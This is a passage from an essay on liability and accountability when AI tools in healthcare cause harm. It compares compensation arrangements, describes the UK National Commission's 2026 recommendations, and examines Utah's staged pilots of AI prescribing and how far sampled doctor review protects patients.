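The table assumes that the radiologist read the scan carelessly and that the missed bleed led to the patient's brain damage.

| Proposal | Does the patient get an explanation? | Compensation? | Does the hospital become safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician stays answerable | Yes, about how the radiologist read the scan, but not about the tool or the hospital's procedure | Yes, after proving negligence | A little: one radiologist may change their habits |
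| Responsibility follows control | Partly: each party explains its own share | Yes, but perhaps after a long dispute over the shares | Yes, if each party fixes what it controls |
| The hospital answers for everything | Yes, from the organisation that holds most of the records | Yes, without having to identify the person at fault | Yes: the hospital can require a second reading of disputed scans |
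| The developer is strictly liable | Only that the tool raised a correct flag | No, because the tool wasn't defective | Hardly |
| A public fund pays | Not from the fund itself | Yes, without having to prove negligence | Only if someone investigates the claims it receives |

Holding the hospital accountable works best here, provided the radiologist still explains their own part. The best arrangement is different in the earlier example of the faulty update, where the tool and a careful radiologist both miss a faint bleed. The radiologist can explain very little, and the hospital may have had no warning that the update was faulty. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to find out what went wrong, and a fund would pay the patient even if experts decided that missing such a faint bleed wasn't a defect.

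A sensible arrangement would therefore make the hospital the first to explain and pay, and let it recover money from a developer whose tool was defective. The radiologist would answer for their own conduct to the family and the regulator. A fund would compensate patients whose injuries nobody could reasonably have prevented. The fund is the hardest part to defend, because patients in England who are injured by ordinary treatment without anyone's fault usually receive nothing, and it isn't obvious why patients injured when AI is used should be treated differently.

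### The UK's National Commission

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, whose final report came out on 10 September 2026, heard from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that the commission's call for evidence asked about liability and responsibility as well as monitoring. Of the 761 respondents to that call, 73 percent thought current regulation was insufficient, but the question was about safety and performance, so their answers don't show who they thought should pay when something goes wrong.

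The Commission's central conclusion was that regulation should be "proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). It recommended continuous monitoring, and that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. A new model would first be used under close supervision, and would get fuller authorisation only after performing well with real patients. Public access to safety information might help the family in the CT case discover that other hospitals had complained about false alarms.

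The Commission was more cautious about liability. Its report made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law, perhaps because the Law Commission is already reviewing it. Medical Protection, the doctors' defence society, was disappointed by the omission, but welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" and its view that they shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage.

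The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, had said that patients wanted clear accountability if things went wrong and that the recommendations delivered it. The recommendations should make it clearer who has to monitor a tool and report problems. But unless liability law changes, an NHS patient injured by faulty software will still be unsure whether the developer has to pay.

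Much will also depend on money and staff. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The government has accepted that hospitals should check how their AI tools perform, but a hospital can't do so without staff for the task.

### When no clinician makes the decision

All of this assumes that a clinician somewhere makes the final decision. In Utah, that is starting to change. Besides Doctronic's pilot for renewing prescriptions, the state has one by Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026 and lets AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, explains that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and that doctors check its work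 less and less:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription. That doctor can answer for the decision in the usual way.
- From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. The doctor can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment.
- After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample, so most patients receive a prescription that no doctor has seen.

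Doctronic's plan has similar stages.

The early stages may be too short to reveal uncommon errors. If one prescription in 200 were harmful, there would be about a 61 percent chance that the first 100 contained none. By the 500th, the chance of having seen none would fall to about 8 percent, assuming the doctors recognised every harmful prescription they reviewed.

Checking a sample of prescriptions protects future patients better than it protects the patient whose prescription is wrong. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, five of them harmful, and a doctor checks 50 at random. The doctor has about a 23 percent chance of finding at least one harmful prescription in a week, and about a 92 percent chance over ten weeks. The company would probably learn of the problem in that time, but about 47 of the 50 harmful prescriptions would have reached patients unchecked.

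When nobody at a clinic decided to prescribe a drug, the company that runs the AI should answer for the prescription. A doctor who checks a sample of the AI's prescriptions can explain those checks, but can't give reasons for a prescription they never saw. The state should also explain its part, because it agreed to let the company prescribe this way and can end the pilot. A patient can reasonably ask state officials why they thought 500 patients were enough before doctors began checking only a sample.

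Taking the doctor out of the decision could make the company's liability clearer, because a company whose AI prescribes alone can't argue that a clinician made the final choice. A court could ask whether a competent doctor would have issued the same prescription. This seems a fair standard, since the software is doing a doctor's job.

Tanner reports that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah is considering shared liability. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the insurance could be a sign that technology companies expect to bear some liability. The insurance helps patients because an insurer can pay a claim that might bankrupt a young company. But an insurer doesn't explain a decision to a patient, and the software has no medical licence to lose. The state would have to address both problems in its agreement with the company, for instance by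 requiring that a named doctor answer patients' questions and that an independent investigator examine every serious injury.

The AMA argues that AI agents should have to earn clinical authority through evidence, as Bruce reports in *AMA* (2026). Utah's stages fit that idea only if the company has to show good results before it moves on, rather than just reach its 500th patient. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because mistakes with them are rarely serious, but a good record there would be little evidence that the same approach is safe for blood thinners.

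### Who controls the agents?

Hospitals are also considering AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. At a *Newsweek* event in New York in October 2026, Anderson described a "standoff" between many American health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control these agents and who will be responsible for them. He said health care providers remain liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Tanner's article quotes no laboratory, so it gives only one account of what the two sides want.

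Control over an AI agent is hard to assign to the hospital or the developer alone. Suppose a hospital lets an agent read patients' records and order blood tests. The hospital decides which records the agent can open and whether a nurse must approve each order. The developer decides how the underlying model behaves and may replace it with a new version. If the new version starts ordering the wrong tests, the hospital can switch the agent off once somebody notices, but only the developer could have tested the new version before release.

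Under the AMA's principle, the laboratory should be accountable for changes that the hospital had no chance to test or refuse, and the hospital for the permissions it gave the agent. A contract could set out this division and require the laboratory to give notice of each new version and keep the old one available for a while. Hospitals would then have real control in return for the liability they accept. But patients shouldn't have to wait for the two sides to agree, and in most states they would still bring their claims against the hospital or the doctor.
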